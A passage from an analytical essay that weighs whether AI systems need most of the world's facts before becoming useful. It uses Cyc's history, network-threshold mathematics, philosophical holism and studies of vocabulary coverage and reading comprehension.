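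Hanson and Lenat both thought knowledge was the bottleneck, but only Lenat expected a crossover. Lenat was thinking about one system that would learn faster as it knew more, while Hanson was thinking about many groups sharing the work. Hanson had earlier discussed Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse in the 1960s and tried to use its own tools to build better ones, but never pulled far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is mostly content, one team with a clever new design still lacks most of what it needs, so it is less likely to leap ahead suddenly.

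This reasoning assumes that a leading team will keep needing other people's contributions. A system that could read everything on its own would need them much less, and Hanson didn't rule out such a system. He called it reasonable to enter knowledge by hand until a system could learn by itself, but he thought Cyc held too small a fraction of common sense for human-level AI to be close. His case for a continuum therefore depends on how much there is to know and how many people supply it, and Lenat's threshold could still exist at some point on that continuum.

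### What the failure counts against

Read literally, the early forecasts were wrong. Cyc reached a million statements, and then many millions more, but learning by reading didn't take over. A defender could reply that the true total was far larger than a million and that Cyc never reached 20% of it. That may be true, but a threshold can't be tested if it is raised whenever a project approaches it, and Lenat and Feigenbaum had insisted that AI researchers should build programs whose results could prove them wrong.

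Cyc's failure is stronger evidence against entering logic by hand than against a knowledge threshold. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world, but treats how to encode it as a separate question. Cyc tested only one way of encoding it. Its stored facts didn't give it the ability to turn English into logic, so it couldn't show whether a well-informed reader learns much faster than an ignorant one. Some researchers still want something like Cyc for other reasons. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, write that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose knowledge resource persists.

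Lenat's claim that a machine must be given a large body of facts before it can learn from text has held up less well. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the idle wishes of researchers who hoped to avoid the hard work. Language models have since learned from text without starting from any hand-entered facts.

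## When does interconnection produce a threshold?

Lenat and Feigenbaum's calculation produced no sharp threshold because it used the chance of knowing one concept at a time. Interconnection produces a threshold only if a program needs several facts together. Simple mathematical models show how sharp that threshold would be and how much knowledge it would take to reach it, but the results depend heavily on what "interconnected" means.

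### Tasks that need every piece

A conjunctive task fails if any piece of knowledge it requires is missing. Let f be the knowledge share, a number from 0 to 1, and k the number of pieces the task needs. If a system knows a random selection of all the facts, its chance of knowing any particular piece is f, and its chance of knowing all k is f^k.

| Pieces needed (k) | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.8 | f = 0.9 | f = 0.99 |
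|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.00003 | 0.37 |

When a task requires ten facts, a system that knows 20% of the facts succeeds about once in ten million attempts, and one that knows 90% succeeds about once in three. This is the simplest mathematical case for the interconnected-knowledge argument, and in it a system gains most of its usefulness only when it knows nearly all the facts.

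The rise is less sudden than it looks from the small numbers, though. The slope of the curve is k × f^(k−1), which is at most k, so with ten pieces an extra percentage point of knowledge adds at most ten points of success. Success goes from 10% to 90% as knowledge goes from 79% to 99%. A larger k makes the rise steeper but also moves it closer to complete knowledge. With a hundred pieces, even a 10% success rate requires knowing 97.7% of the facts. Nobody knows that much about the world, yet people are useful. Either most tasks don't need a hundred pieces drawn at random from everything there is to know, or people can manage without some of them.

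Arora and Goyal (2023) used a similar construction for text in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. In their model, each piece of text draws on k randomly chosen skills, and a reader must use all of them to understand it. They wanted to explain why larger language models can combine more skills. Nayak and Varshney (2024) point out in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* that under this theory, the number of skills a language model can combine grows slowly, without a sudden transition.

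The extremely low success rates also depend on every task needing the same number of pieces. In *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, Liao, Chang and Hong (2024) let the number vary from text to text in a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent random events. If the average is c, a reader with knowledge share f has a chance of e^(−c(1−f)) of knowing everything in a text, where e is about 2.718. With an average of ten and a knowledge share of 0.2, that chance is about one in 3,000, over 3,000 times as high as when every text needs exactly ten pieces. The chance is higher because a few texts need only two or three pieces, and those are the ones a reader who knows little can understand. At a knowledge share of 0.9, the variation makes little difference.

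People also don't learn facts in a random order. Someone who knows nine of the ten facts needed for baking bread probably knows the tenth. In the extreme case, a system knows everything about a fifth of all subjects and nothing about the rest. If each task stays within one subject, the system succeeds at 20% of them, however many facts each task requires. This complicates Christiano's second objection, that a general system would understand a little about every domain, because spreading a given number of facts across every domain is the least useful way to distribute them for conjunctive tasks.

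### Links alone are not enough

The phrase "everything is entangled with everything else" suggests a network in which facts are nodes and the relations between them are links. Networks can have thresholds. One example is percolation, in which one large connected cluster suddenly appears as nodes or links are added.

Suppose each fact has links to c others on average, placed at random, and a system knows a share f of the facts. A known fact then has about f × c known neighbours. Each of these leads to f × c more, so the number of facts within reach is multiplied by f × c at every step. If f × c is below 1, the chain soon dies out and the system's knowledge consists of small islands. If it is above 1, a giant cluster forms. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved the underlying theorem in 1960, and the textbook chapter *Introduction to graphs* gives a formula for the cluster's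 size. If γ is the share of known facts that belong to it, then

1 − γ = e^(−f × c × γ)

With ten links per fact, the threshold comes when the system knows 10% of the facts. At 11%, the giant cluster contains about 18% of what the system knows. At 15% it contains 58%, and at 20% it contains 80%. Christiano's hypothetical system, which understood 20% of the world, could therefore follow links from most of the things it knew to most of the others.

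More links per fact lower the threshold. With a hundred links per fact, 1% of the facts is enough. The threshold would be 80% only if each fact had 1.25 links on average, which is nearly the opposite of everything being entangled. The cluster also grows gradually from nothing once the threshold is passed. So connection alone doesn't support the claim that a system needs a large share of the facts.

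### When facts depend on each other jointly

The argument is stronger if a fact is useless until the system has several related facts. Suppose a fact makes sense only when at least three related facts, its neighbours, make sense too. One can find the facts that make sense by removing every known fact with fewer than three known neighbours, then repeating this until no more can be removed. Mathematicians call what remains the 3-core, or the k-core if each fact needs k neighbours.

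Pittel, Spencer and Wormald proved in *Sudden Emergence of a Giant k-Core in a Random Graph* (1996) that the 3-core of a large random network appears abruptly. When the average number of links per node is just below 3.35, there is almost certainly no 3-core. Just above 3.35, the 3-core contains about 27% of the nodes. The 4-core appears at 5.14 links with 43% of the nodes, and the 5-core at 6.81 links with 55%. The 2-core, by contrast, grows gradually, starting at the same point as the ordinary giant cluster.

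A similar jump occurs if each fact must belong to large clusters in two networks. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need power. A failure in one network causes failures in the other, which cause further failures in the first. A single random network with c links per node holds together as long as more than 1/c of its nodes are working, but two interdependent ones need about 2.46/c. At that threshold, a cluster containing 1.26/c of all the nodes appears all at once. By analogy, a word might be useful only if it is connected both to other words and to experience of what it refers to.

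These thresholds are abrupt, but most are still fairly low when links are dense. Bashan and Havlin (2011) studied a stricter kind of dependence in *The combined effect of connectivity and dependency links on percolation of networks*. They divided the nodes into groups of s, in which losing one member disables all the others. A group survives with probability f^s, as in a conjunctive task, and the surviving nodes must also link up into one large cluster. The last three rows of the following table come from their formulas, and every row assumes ten links per fact.

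| What a fact needs in order to be useful | Knowledge share at which a large cluster appears | Share of known facts in the cluster when it appears |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the cluster | 10% | grows from 0% |
| Links to the cluster in two networks | 25% | 51% |
| Three neighbours in the cluster | 34% | 27% |
| Four neighbours in the cluster | 51% | 43% |
| Five neighbours in the cluster | 68% | 55% |
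| A link, and its one partner fact | 50% | 25% |
| A link, and four partner facts | 83% | 32% |
| A link, and nine partner facts | 93% | 39% |

Groups of five or ten produce the pattern the argument describes, with dense connections and a sudden change at a threshold that requires a large share of the facts. The share of facts in complete groups, which is about 38% for groups of five when 83% of all facts are known, rises smoothly as knowledge grows. The sudden change comes from also requiring the complete groups to connect.

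Real knowledge, however, differs from a random network. "Water" has links to far more concepts than "spark plug" does. *k-core organization of complex networks* reports that the jump disappears if links are distributed unevenly enough, and that every k-core of a very large network then survives heavy random damage. By contrast, Buldyrev and colleagues found that unevenness makes interdependent networks more fragile, because a node with many links in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. Facts also link mostly to other facts about the same subject, while links in a random network aren't grouped by subject. For networks in which links join only nearby nodes, *Equivalent-neighbor k-core percolation in two dimensions* (2026) describes it as unclear whether the k-core transition still combines a jump with growing sensitivity to small changes.

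### Learning by reading

Premise 4 of the interconnected-knowledge argument is about how quickly a system learns, and therefore about the learning curve. Suppose every sentence contains ten concepts, and a reader can work out an unknown concept only if it knows the other nine. When it meets an unknown concept, the chance that it knows the rest of the sentence is f^9. Since a share 1 − f of all concepts is still unknown, its learning speed is proportional to

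f^9 × (1 − f)

Learning is about 95,000 times as fast at f = 0.9 as at f = 0.2. A reader going from 20% to 90% would do about 95% of its reading before it reached 30%. Learning is fastest at exactly 90%, then slows because so little is left to learn.

A small number of easy sentences largely removes the plateau. Suppose the reader meets an unknown concept in a sentence with only one other concept one time in twenty. Its learning speed is then proportional to (0.95 × f^9 + 0.05 × f) × (1 − f). At f = 0.2, the reader learns about 20,000 times as fast as before, and only about five times more slowly than at f = 0.9. Going from 20% to 30% takes less than a quarter of its reading. (If 5% of sentences are this short, rather than 5% of encounters with a concept, the gain is about 3,900 times, because the reader can learn fewer concepts from a short sentence.) Random variation in sentence length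 has a similar effect. If sentences average ten concepts but vary as they do in the model by Liao and colleagues, learning at 90% is only about 140 times as fast as at 20%.

These calculations assume an endless supply of new sentences. Liao and colleagues instead give their reader a fixed stock of texts to reread. The reader first learns from texts that contain a single skill. Some other texts then have only one unknown skill, so it can learn from those too, and it continues until no such texts remain. The result depends on R, the number of texts in the stock divided by the number of skills.

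If texts contain five skills on average, their equations imply that a reader with R = 2.4 gets stuck after learning about 18% of the skills and understands fewer than 2% of new texts. A reader with R = 2.5 learns practically all of the skills. This sudden change closely resembles the "click" that Christiano described, and usefulness would jump with it even if usefulness were proportional to knowledge.

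An earlier paper, *Structure of large random hypergraphs* (Darling and Norris, 2005), derives exact formulas for the same kind of jump. In its model, an item can be identified once all the other items in some set containing it have been identified. Darling and Norris thought this rule was relevant to "knowledge-based structures". In one example, most sets have six or seven members and very few have only one. The process stops after identifying about 2% of the items when there are 1,185 sets per item, but identifies nearly all of them when there are 1,200.

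How much text the reader needs depends mainly on how many skills each text contains. The threshold is about 86 texts per skill if texts average ten skills, and about 460,000 if they average twenty, according to the equations of Liao and colleagues. If there are a million concepts to learn, as Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated, the totals are 86 million and 460 billion texts. Large language models train on far more than 86 million sentences, but 460 billion is on the scale of their whole training data. A modest difference in the number of skills per sentence could therefore determine whether a system passes the threshold almost unnoticed or gets stuck below it.

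The threshold also depends heavily on how many unknown skills a reader can work out at once. When texts average five skills, a reader that can work out two at once needs about 0.6 texts per skill, compared with 2.5 for a reader that can work out only one. People often guess at several unfamiliar words in a paragraph and correct the guesses later, so a strict one-at-a-time rule probably exaggerates the threshold.

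*Critical random hypergraphs* (Goldschmidt, 2005) works out how easy and hard sets combine. Applied to reading, a two-concept sentence is a link between its concepts, so if every sentence has two concepts, learning spreads as in ordinary percolation. It can spread from a single concept to a large share of the rest once the number of two-concept sentences exceeds half the number of concepts. The number of three-concept sentences determines whether the change is gradual. With fewer than one for every six concepts, the share within reach grows smoothly from zero, and with more, it jumps.

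The number of thresholds is also unclear. Liao and colleagues found that when texts mix skills from several subjects, such as mathematics and law, the thresholds for those subjects coincide, so a system learns all of them together or none. When specialised skills build on basic ones, the two levels have separate thresholds. Nayak and Varshney extended this to many levels, where a system gains an advanced skill only after all of its prerequisites. Their model predicts several plateaus with a rise after each. An observer could easily mistake one of these plateaus for the end of progress, but the earlier rises would already have made the system useful for simpler tasks.

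### The weakest domain or the average?

A system's usefulness can also have a threshold because its work depends on its weakest domain. Suppose it is fully competent in nine domains and 10% competent in a tenth. Becoming fully competent in the tenth would raise its average competence from 91% to 100%, but its minimum from 10% to 100%.

Most work falls between these extremes, because strength in one domain can partly make up for weakness in another. Let a₁ to aₙ be a system's competence in n domains, and let r be a number that describes how far such substitution is possible. A general formula for usefulness is then

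U = ((a₁^r + a₂^r + … + aₙ^r) / n)^(1/r)

When r = 1, U is the average, and as r becomes more negative, U approaches the minimum. For the system with one weak domain, U is 53% at r = −1 and 16% at r = −5. So a single weakness ruins the work only if other strengths can hardly compensate for it.

Even if an AI is only as useful as its weakest essential domain allows, a threshold isn't guaranteed, because usefulness rises smoothly when all domains improve together. Developers who are paid according to the weakest domain will work on it first, which keeps the levels close together. Usefulness rises suddenly only if some essential domain stays weak despite their efforts and then improves quickly.

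If the domains depend on each other fact by fact, however, the minimum can produce a jump of its own. *Robustness of a Network of Networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) extends the work on two interdependent networks to any number. A giant cluster forms gradually in a single network but abruptly in two or more interdependent ones. With ten links per node, the threshold is at 25% of the nodes for two networks, 38% for five and 47% for ten. A system therefore needs a larger share of the facts when there are more domains, but still less than half of them with ten domains. These figures assume complete dependence between networks, and Gao and colleagues note that partial dependence would make the networks more robust.

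For the economy as a whole, the natural measure is an average over tasks, like Open Philanthropy's, even if each task depends on the weakest of its domains. In a simple model with ten domains, there are many tasks, each requiring complete mastery of between one and five domains, and the total value is divided equally among the tasks requiring one domain, two domains, and so on. A system that has mastered two domains can do about 4% of the work. With five domains it can do 17%, with eight 49%, and with nine 70%. The later domains add more than the early ones, but the system never suddenly becomes useful.

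### Conditions for a threshold

For a system to stay nearly useless until it has most of the relevant facts, all of these conditions have to hold at least roughly:

- Almost all valuable tasks need many pieces. If just 5% of the value comes from tasks that need one piece, a system with a fifth of the facts can deliver 1% of the full value. With ten-piece tasks alone, it would deliver a hundred-thousandth as much.
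- The pieces are scattered across what the system knows and doesn't know. If a task's pieces all belong to one subject, a system can be useful in that subject while it is ignorant of others.
- A missing piece is fatal. Suppose the system can guess or look up a missing piece half the time. With a fifth of the facts, its success rate on ten-piece tasks rises from one in ten million to about one in 165. With 80% of the facts, it rises from 11% to 35%.
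- Partly correct work is worthless. Tests that give no credit for it can also make steady progress look sudden.

A sudden change in learning requires different conditions. Texts that teach one thing at a time must be rare, the reader must be poor at working out several unknowns together, and it must previously have had slightly too little text. How many years the change would take depends on how quickly the supply of text and computing power grows.

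The conditions on easy tasks and easy texts are the most fragile, since exceptions of a few percent would break them. They are more likely to hold within one demanding job than across everything people might ask an AI to do, because an employer can't pick out the easy parts of the job.

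## Is partial knowledge useless to people?

Everyone starts out knowing almost nothing. If facts are so entangled that knowing a small share of them is worthless, the effect should show in people with partial knowledge, such as children, students new to a subject, and readers who don't know some of the words in a text. Psychologists and teachers have studied all three groups, but philosophers came to the idea of entanglement first, by asking what it takes to hold even one belief.

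### Holism

Holism is the view that the meaning or content of one belief depends on many others. Its best-known modern source is W. V. Quine's essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), which argued against the idea that each statement about the world can be confirmed or refuted by its own set of observations. Suppose a chemist predicts that a liquid will boil at 80 degrees, and it doesn't. The theory may be wrong, but the thermometer may also be broken or the sample impure, so the failed prediction counts only against all these assumptions together. Quine concluded that our statements are tested against experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". Many empiricists of the time thought a statement's meaning lay in the observations that would support it. If they were right, only science as a whole has a meaning of its own.

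Quine later softened this view, writing in "Five Milestones of Empiricism" (1981) that a modest chunk of theory is usually enough to yield a prediction. This matters for the interconnected-knowledge argument because, if the chunks are modest, a system can have the one about cooking without the one about constitutional law.

Donald Davidson applied holism to beliefs. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he discussed a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak tree. To believe that the cat is in the tree, the dog would need the concept of a tree. Davidson doubted that any creature could have that concept without many other beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and burn. This resembles premise 1, that facts depend on one another, but Davidson added that a thinker needs many beliefs about trees but can do without any particular one. So his view is closer to the networks in which a fact needs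 several neighbours, and any several will do, than to a conjunctive task, which fails if one piece is missing.

Both sides of the dispute could quote section 141 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*. He wrote that we begin by believing a whole system of propositions rather than a single one, adding in brackets, "Light dawns gradually over the whole." On this view, we acquire the system as a whole, as the interconnected-knowledge argument requires, but we acquire it gradually. Christiano expected a general AI system to develop in much the same way.

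### Degrees of understanding

In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked strong holism, the view that the content of each belief depends on all of a person's other beliefs. If this were true, two people could share one belief only if they shared every belief, and no two people do. Someone who learned one new fact would no longer hold any of their earlier beliefs. Nobody could learn a language word by word, because understanding any word would require already knowing the rest. Fodor and Lepore found no argument for holism good enough to justify accepting these consequences.

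They also identified a faulty inference that often leads people to holism. A belief plausibly depends on some other beliefs, and it is hard to draw a principled line between those that matter and those that don't, but it doesn't follow that they all matter. The claim that "everything is entangled with everything else" relies on the same inference from some to all.

Fodor and Lepore objected to the natural reply that two people's beliefs need only be similar. They argued that similarity seems to require something the two people have exactly in common, which strong holism rules out. Their objection is a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but a less serious one for a claim about usefulness. A nurse and a patient can both act on the belief that the pills are in the blue box, even though the nurse knows far more about pills.

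Philosophers who write about understanding have mostly treated it as a matter of degree. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), contrasted it with knowledge of single facts. A person either knows that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 or doesn't, but can understand the Norman Conquest more or less well. For Kvanvig, understanding means grasping how a large body of information fits together, and a person can do that while being wrong about minor points.

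Catherine Elgin allowed for mistakes about central points too. Her "Understanding and the Facts" (2007) discusses a young child who thinks that people descended from apes. Strictly speaking, people and modern apes descended from a common ancestor, so the child is wrong about the main claim but still has some grasp of human evolution and can build on it.

So someone who accepts that beliefs depend on each other can still expect partial understanding to be useful, though we would need experiments to find out how useful it is.

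### Known words and comprehension

Most of the relevant experiments are about vocabulary. Researchers in language teaching want to know what share of the words in a text a learner must know to read it without help. They call this share coverage, and they count a repeated word such as "the" each time it appears.

The most influential study is *Unknown vocabulary density and reading comprehension* by Hu and Nation (2000). They gave a story to 66 non-native English speakers preparing for university, and replaced its rarest words with invented ones so that the students wouldn't know them. Four groups of 16 or 17 students read versions with different coverage, then took a multiple-choice test and a written recall test. Hu and Nation defined adequate comprehension as at least 12 out of 14 on the first test and 70 out of 124 on the second.

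| Words known | Average, multiple choice (of 14) | Average, recall (of 124) | Readers with adequate comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.1 | 24.6 | None |
| 90% | 9.5 | 51.3 | 19% |
| 95% | 10.2 | 61.0 | 35–41%, depending on the test |
| 100% | 12.2 | 77.2 | 59% on both tests |

Average recall rose with coverage in almost a straight line, by about 27 points between 80% and 90% and about 26 between 90% and 100%. Readers at 80% remembered about a third as much as those who knew every word, although none of them understood the story adequately. Most readers still failed to understand it adequately with one word in twenty missing, so the last column alone looks like good evidence for a threshold.

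Teachers often cite 98% as the coverage a reader needs, but Hu and Nation didn't test that level. *How Large a Vocabulary Is Needed For Reading and Listening?* (Nation, 2006) describes the figure as a calculation from a curve fitted to the four groups. In *Thresholds, Text Coverage, Vocabulary Size, and Reading Comprehension in Applied Linguistics*, Larson (2021) reanalyzed the data and reported errors in that calculation. Larson also repeated the experiment with 138 students in Thailand and found that coverage explained much less of the difference between readers than the original study suggested.

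The fullest evidence on the shape of the curve comes from Schmitt, Jiang and Grabe (2011), in *The Percentage of Words Known in a Text and Reading Comprehension*. Their 661 learners, from eight countries, ticked the words they knew on a list of 120 taken from two articles. The list also contained 30 invented words, and the researchers excluded anyone who ticked four or more of those. The learners then read the unaltered articles and answered 30 questions on each.

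Average comprehension rose from about 50% among readers who knew 90% of the words to 75% among those who knew them all. The rise was steady apart from a small dip at 93%, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that there was no threshold. Forty native speakers did only slightly better than learners who knew the same share of the words. Scores also varied so widely that some readers who knew 90% of the words did better than the average reader who knew them all.

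The study had too few usable answers from learners with less than 90% coverage, so the straight line covers only the top tenth of the range. This gap is important for the interconnected-knowledge argument because a sharp change could still occur at lower coverage, though the results from Hu and Nation's group at 80% show no sign of one above that level.

### How pass marks create thresholds

In *Lexical Coverage and Reading Comprehension Revisited*, Webb, Pellicer-Sánchez and Wang (2025) repeated part of Hu and Nation's experiment, testing 94 advanced learners at a British university. They used the same story and multiple-choice test, added a version with 98% coverage, and counted how many readers reached each of several pass marks from earlier research.

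| Words known | Average score | Readers scoring at least 55% | Readers scoring at least 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 19 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| 95% | 74% | 21 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 98% | 82% | 25 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| 100% | 90% | 21 of 22 | 20 of 22 |

Whether the same readers show a threshold depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 55%, nearly everyone passes at every level of coverage. With a pass mark of 85%, the share who pass more than doubles between 95% and 98% coverage, although the average score rises by only eight points. Many readers were just below the mark, so a modest improvement was enough for them to pass.

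An older figure of 95% came about in a similar way. In 1989, the linguist Batia Laufer looked for the coverage that best separated students who scored at least 55% on a reading test from those who didn't. She chose 55% because it was the lowest passing grade at the University of Haifa. If the passing grade had been higher, the supposed threshold would probably have been higher too.

Later results also don't fit neatly with a sharp threshold. Kremmel, Indrarathne and colleagues (2023), in *Unknown Vocabulary Density and Reading Comprehension*, tested 104 adults in Sri Lanka and couldn't fully reproduce the original findings. On a factual text, readers with 98% coverage did somewhat better than those with 100%, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. In a 2020 experiment by Laufer, summarised by Webb and colleagues, readers had to work out the meanings of unknown words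 as they read. They scored 81% at 90% coverage, 82% at 95% and 81% at 98%. Webb and colleagues think the task probably explains why the scores were so similar. If so, not knowing a word did little harm once readers seriously tried to guess its meaning.

### A high floor under a smooth slope

The vocabulary studies suggest that readers must know most of the words in a text before they understand much of it. A straight line through Hu and Nation's recall scores at 80% and 90% coverage, extended downward, would reach zero at about 71%. The line from Schmitt and colleagues would reach zero at about 70%. Real readers would probably still pick up the topic there, so the curve must flatten somewhere. Even so, a reader who knows two-thirds of the words on a page may understand very little of it, then improve steadily with each further word.

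This doesn't show that a mind needs most of the facts before any of them are useful, because coverage is a poor measure of how much of the relevant knowledge a reader has. A small set of common words makes up most of any page. Grammatical words such as "the" and "of" made up 40% of one article that Schmitt and colleagues used and 46% of the other. Together with the thousand most common English words, they covered about 80%. A reader with 80% coverage therefore lacks about a third of the words that carry an article's content.

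Nation measured how much of a text common words cover, using a collection of about a million words of British writing. He grouped words into families, so that "inform", "informed" and "information" count once. The most common thousand families made up 78% of the words in the collection. The second thousand added 8%, and the ninth thousand added 0.3%. He estimated that a well-educated native speaker knows around 20,000 families.

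A reader who knows 5% of an educated native speaker's vocabulary recognises nearly four words in five in a text. That is about the same coverage as Hu and Nation's weakest group had, and they recalled about a third as much as readers who knew every word. Reaching 98% coverage takes 8,000 to 9,000 word families, or 40–45% of the native speaker's vocabulary. As the share of vocabulary known increases, comprehension rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If there were a threshold near complete knowledge, comprehension would stay low until the reader knew almost all of the vocabulary, then rise sharply.

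This depends on people learning common words first, which they mostly do. Someone who knew a random 5% of English word families, like the learner in the simplest models of interconnected knowledge, would probably not know "the" or "is" and would find almost every page baffling.

The number of words a reader knows may also reflect other kinds of knowledge. Laufer and Ravenhorst-Kalovski (2010), in *Lexical threshold revisited*, found that small gains in vocabulary went with better comprehension even when they barely raised the share of a text's words that readers knew. The extra words may have helped readers guess unfamiliar ones, or the readers who knew them may have read more and known more about the world.

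### Knowledge of the topic

Readers bring facts to a text as well as vocabulary, and premise 2 is about facts. In the 1980s, Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie asked middle-school students to read an account of a baseball game and re-enact it with wooden figures. Reading skill couldn't make up for missing facts about baseball. According to Edutopia's *Research Zeroes In on a Barrier to Reading (Plus, Tips for Teachers)*, good readers who knew little about the game could recall and summarise no more than poor readers who also knew little about it.

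The best evidence for a threshold in such knowledge comes from *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?* by O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini (2019), who tested 3,534 American high-school students on their knowledge of ecology and then on their understanding of several texts about ecosystems. They fitted two joined straight lines to the scores, and the best fit put the bend at 59% correct on the knowledge test. Knowledge and comprehension were only weakly related below that score (standardised slope 0.18) but strongly related above it (0.81).

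This is close to the curve we would expect if the interconnected-knowledge argument is right, and a sample of thousands makes chance an unlikely explanation. But a score of 59% can overstate how much ecology a student knew, because students could earn points by guessing. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension*, most of the test was a list of 44 words, and students had to decide which were related to ecosystems. Guessing would get about half of them right. The bend came at a score of 33.5, which implies a maximum of about 57. If each word was worth one point and the remaining questions had four options each, guessing every answer would earn about 25 points. A student at the bend would then have known the answers to about a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest.

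Guessing could also explain some of the flatness below the bend. Among students who know very little, differences in score are largely due to luck, and luck on one test doesn't predict comprehension on another. The true relationship could therefore be straighter than the measured one. Still, the bend is probably partly real, since a student who doesn't know what an ecosystem is will have trouble with any text about ecosystems.

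Some words also predicted much better than others whether a student was above the threshold. Students who recognised "ecosystem", "habitat" and "species" as relevant were more likely to be above it, while recognising "bioremediation" and "fauna" was less informative. A student may therefore need a few basic ideas, which are the ones most people encounter first, rather than a large share of all the facts.

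Ludewig, Hübner and Schroeder (2022), in *Vocabulary, text coverage, word frequency and the lexical threshold in elementary school*, set out to test the effect of interconnection itself. They reasoned that a reader understands a text by linking its concepts into a network, and that the number of possible links grows faster than the number of concepts. A reader who knows half the concepts in a text can make only about a quarter of the possible links. Comprehension should therefore rise at an increasing rate as coverage increases.

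The researchers were looking for acceleration due to network effects, and they found some, but the result was nearly a straight line. Among 924 German fourth-graders, comprehension rose about 20% faster above a bend at about 56% coverage than below it. Children at the bend were already answering nearly half the questions correctly. A curved line fitted the data better than a straight one, but it explained only 2.6 percentage points more of the variation in reading ability. The exact position of the bend is uncertain because the researchers estimated coverage from a short vocabulary test and from how common each word was in children's books. They also used only four short texts.

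### Learning before understanding

Young children learn very quickly despite being confused by a great deal, which counts against Premise 4, the claim that a confused learner can't pick up much from what it encounters. In a 1978 experiment, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had a nursery-school teacher ask three- and four-year-olds for "the chromium tray, not the red one". The tray was olive green, and none of the children knew "chromium" as the name of a colour. Some later remembered that it was a colour word without being sure which colour it meant. They had learned part of the meaning and could add the rest another day.

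Older children also learn from texts they only partly understand. Swanborn and de Glopper (1999) combined the results of 20 experiments and found that schoolchildren learned about 15% of the unknown words they met in ordinary reading. They learned about 30% when one word in 150 was unknown, and about 7% when one in ten was. So confusion does slow learning, as premise 4 says, but the harder text contains fifteen times as many unknown words. At these rates, a child who read 1,500 words would learn about three new words from the easier text and about ten from the harder one.

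The total must fall eventually, since a reader learns almost nothing from a page on which every word is new. But children don't have to start with such pages. Parents point at things, use short sentences and repeat themselves, so children often have only one unknown to work out at a time. In the reading model described earlier, a supply of easy material like this largely removes the long wait before learning speeds up.

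Counting is perhaps the clearest case of sudden understanding in early childhood. Karen Wynn found in the early 1990s that many two- and three-year-olds can recite the numbers up to ten but grab a handful when asked for three toys. Over many months they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". A child who knows only "one" and "two" can already fetch two spoons. Soon after learning "three", children can usually count out any number they can recite. This jump is real, but it follows slow progress with a few numbers and is less complete than it looks. In 2012, Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner reported that many children who had made the jump still couldn't say whether a box of five things holds six or seven after one more is added.

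### Threshold concepts

Some education researchers think jumps like this happen throughout university study. Jan Meyer and Ray Land introduced the term "threshold concept" in 2003 for an idea that changes how a student sees a whole subject. Their examples included opportunity cost in economics and the limit in mathematics. A student who grasps opportunity cost sees that an evening at the cinema means giving up whatever else they could have done with that time, as well as the price of the ticket. Meyer and Land described threshold concepts as transformative, probably irreversible, integrative (they reveal connections between other ideas), possibly confined to one subject, and often difficult to learn.

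The student already has many of the facts, and a threshold concept makes them fit together. This is close to the intuition behind the interconnected-knowledge argument, but a threshold concept is a single idea rather than a large share of what there is to know. Meyer and Land also wrote that students may only half-understand such a concept for months, going back and forth and sometimes imitating the experts. A student who only imitates can still solve many standard problems.

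Darrell Rowbottom argued in "Demystifying Threshold Concepts" (2007) that the definition is too loose to test. It is qualified so often with "probably" and "possibly" that it is hard to say what would show that an idea isn't a threshold concept. An idea that transforms one student's view of a subject may also be obvious to another, so whether it is a threshold may depend on the student rather than the concept. Much of the evidence has also come from what teachers and students say about learning, and a student can sincerely remember a sudden change in understanding even if their marks rose gradually throughout the term.

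### From missing words to missing facts

The vocabulary experiments probably understate the harm missing facts would do, because Hu and Nation took away words but left their readers' knowledge of the world intact. Someone who meets an invented word in a story about a frightening phone call can guess its meaning from what they know about phones and fear, but a system that lacked that knowledge would have no basis for a guess.

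Schmitt and colleagues' results give a small indication of the difference. Most of their readers knew something about the subject of one article, climate change, but few knew about the subject of the other, exercise in laboratory mice. At most coverage levels from 94% upward, readers scored 8 to 14 percentage points higher on the climate article. Below 94% there was no clear difference. Perhaps background knowledge helps only when the reader knows enough of the words to apply it, which would be a modest case of interconnection. But only three to six readers at each of those lower levels read the climate article, which is far too few to tell.

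The experiments make partial knowledge look less useful than it is in ordinary life, because the researchers chose the texts. Schmitt and colleagues note that learners with very small vocabularies can read successfully if someone gives them a book at the right level. O'Reilly's students all had to read about ecosystems, and many who fell below the threshold for that topic would have been above it for football or cooking. If each topic has its own threshold, the benefit of knowledge again grows more or less gradually as a person passes more of them.

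Premise 3 is harder to test on readers, since none of these studies measured whether anyone could do a job. The closest measure is the pass mark. A tourist gains something from understanding half of a museum leaflet, but a pharmacist who understands half of a prescription shouldn't fill it. Although comprehension rises almost in a straight line as readers know more of the words, the pharmacist's employer needs a threshold, and where it lies depends on how much harm mistakes would do.

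## Do language models gain knowledge gradually or suddenly?

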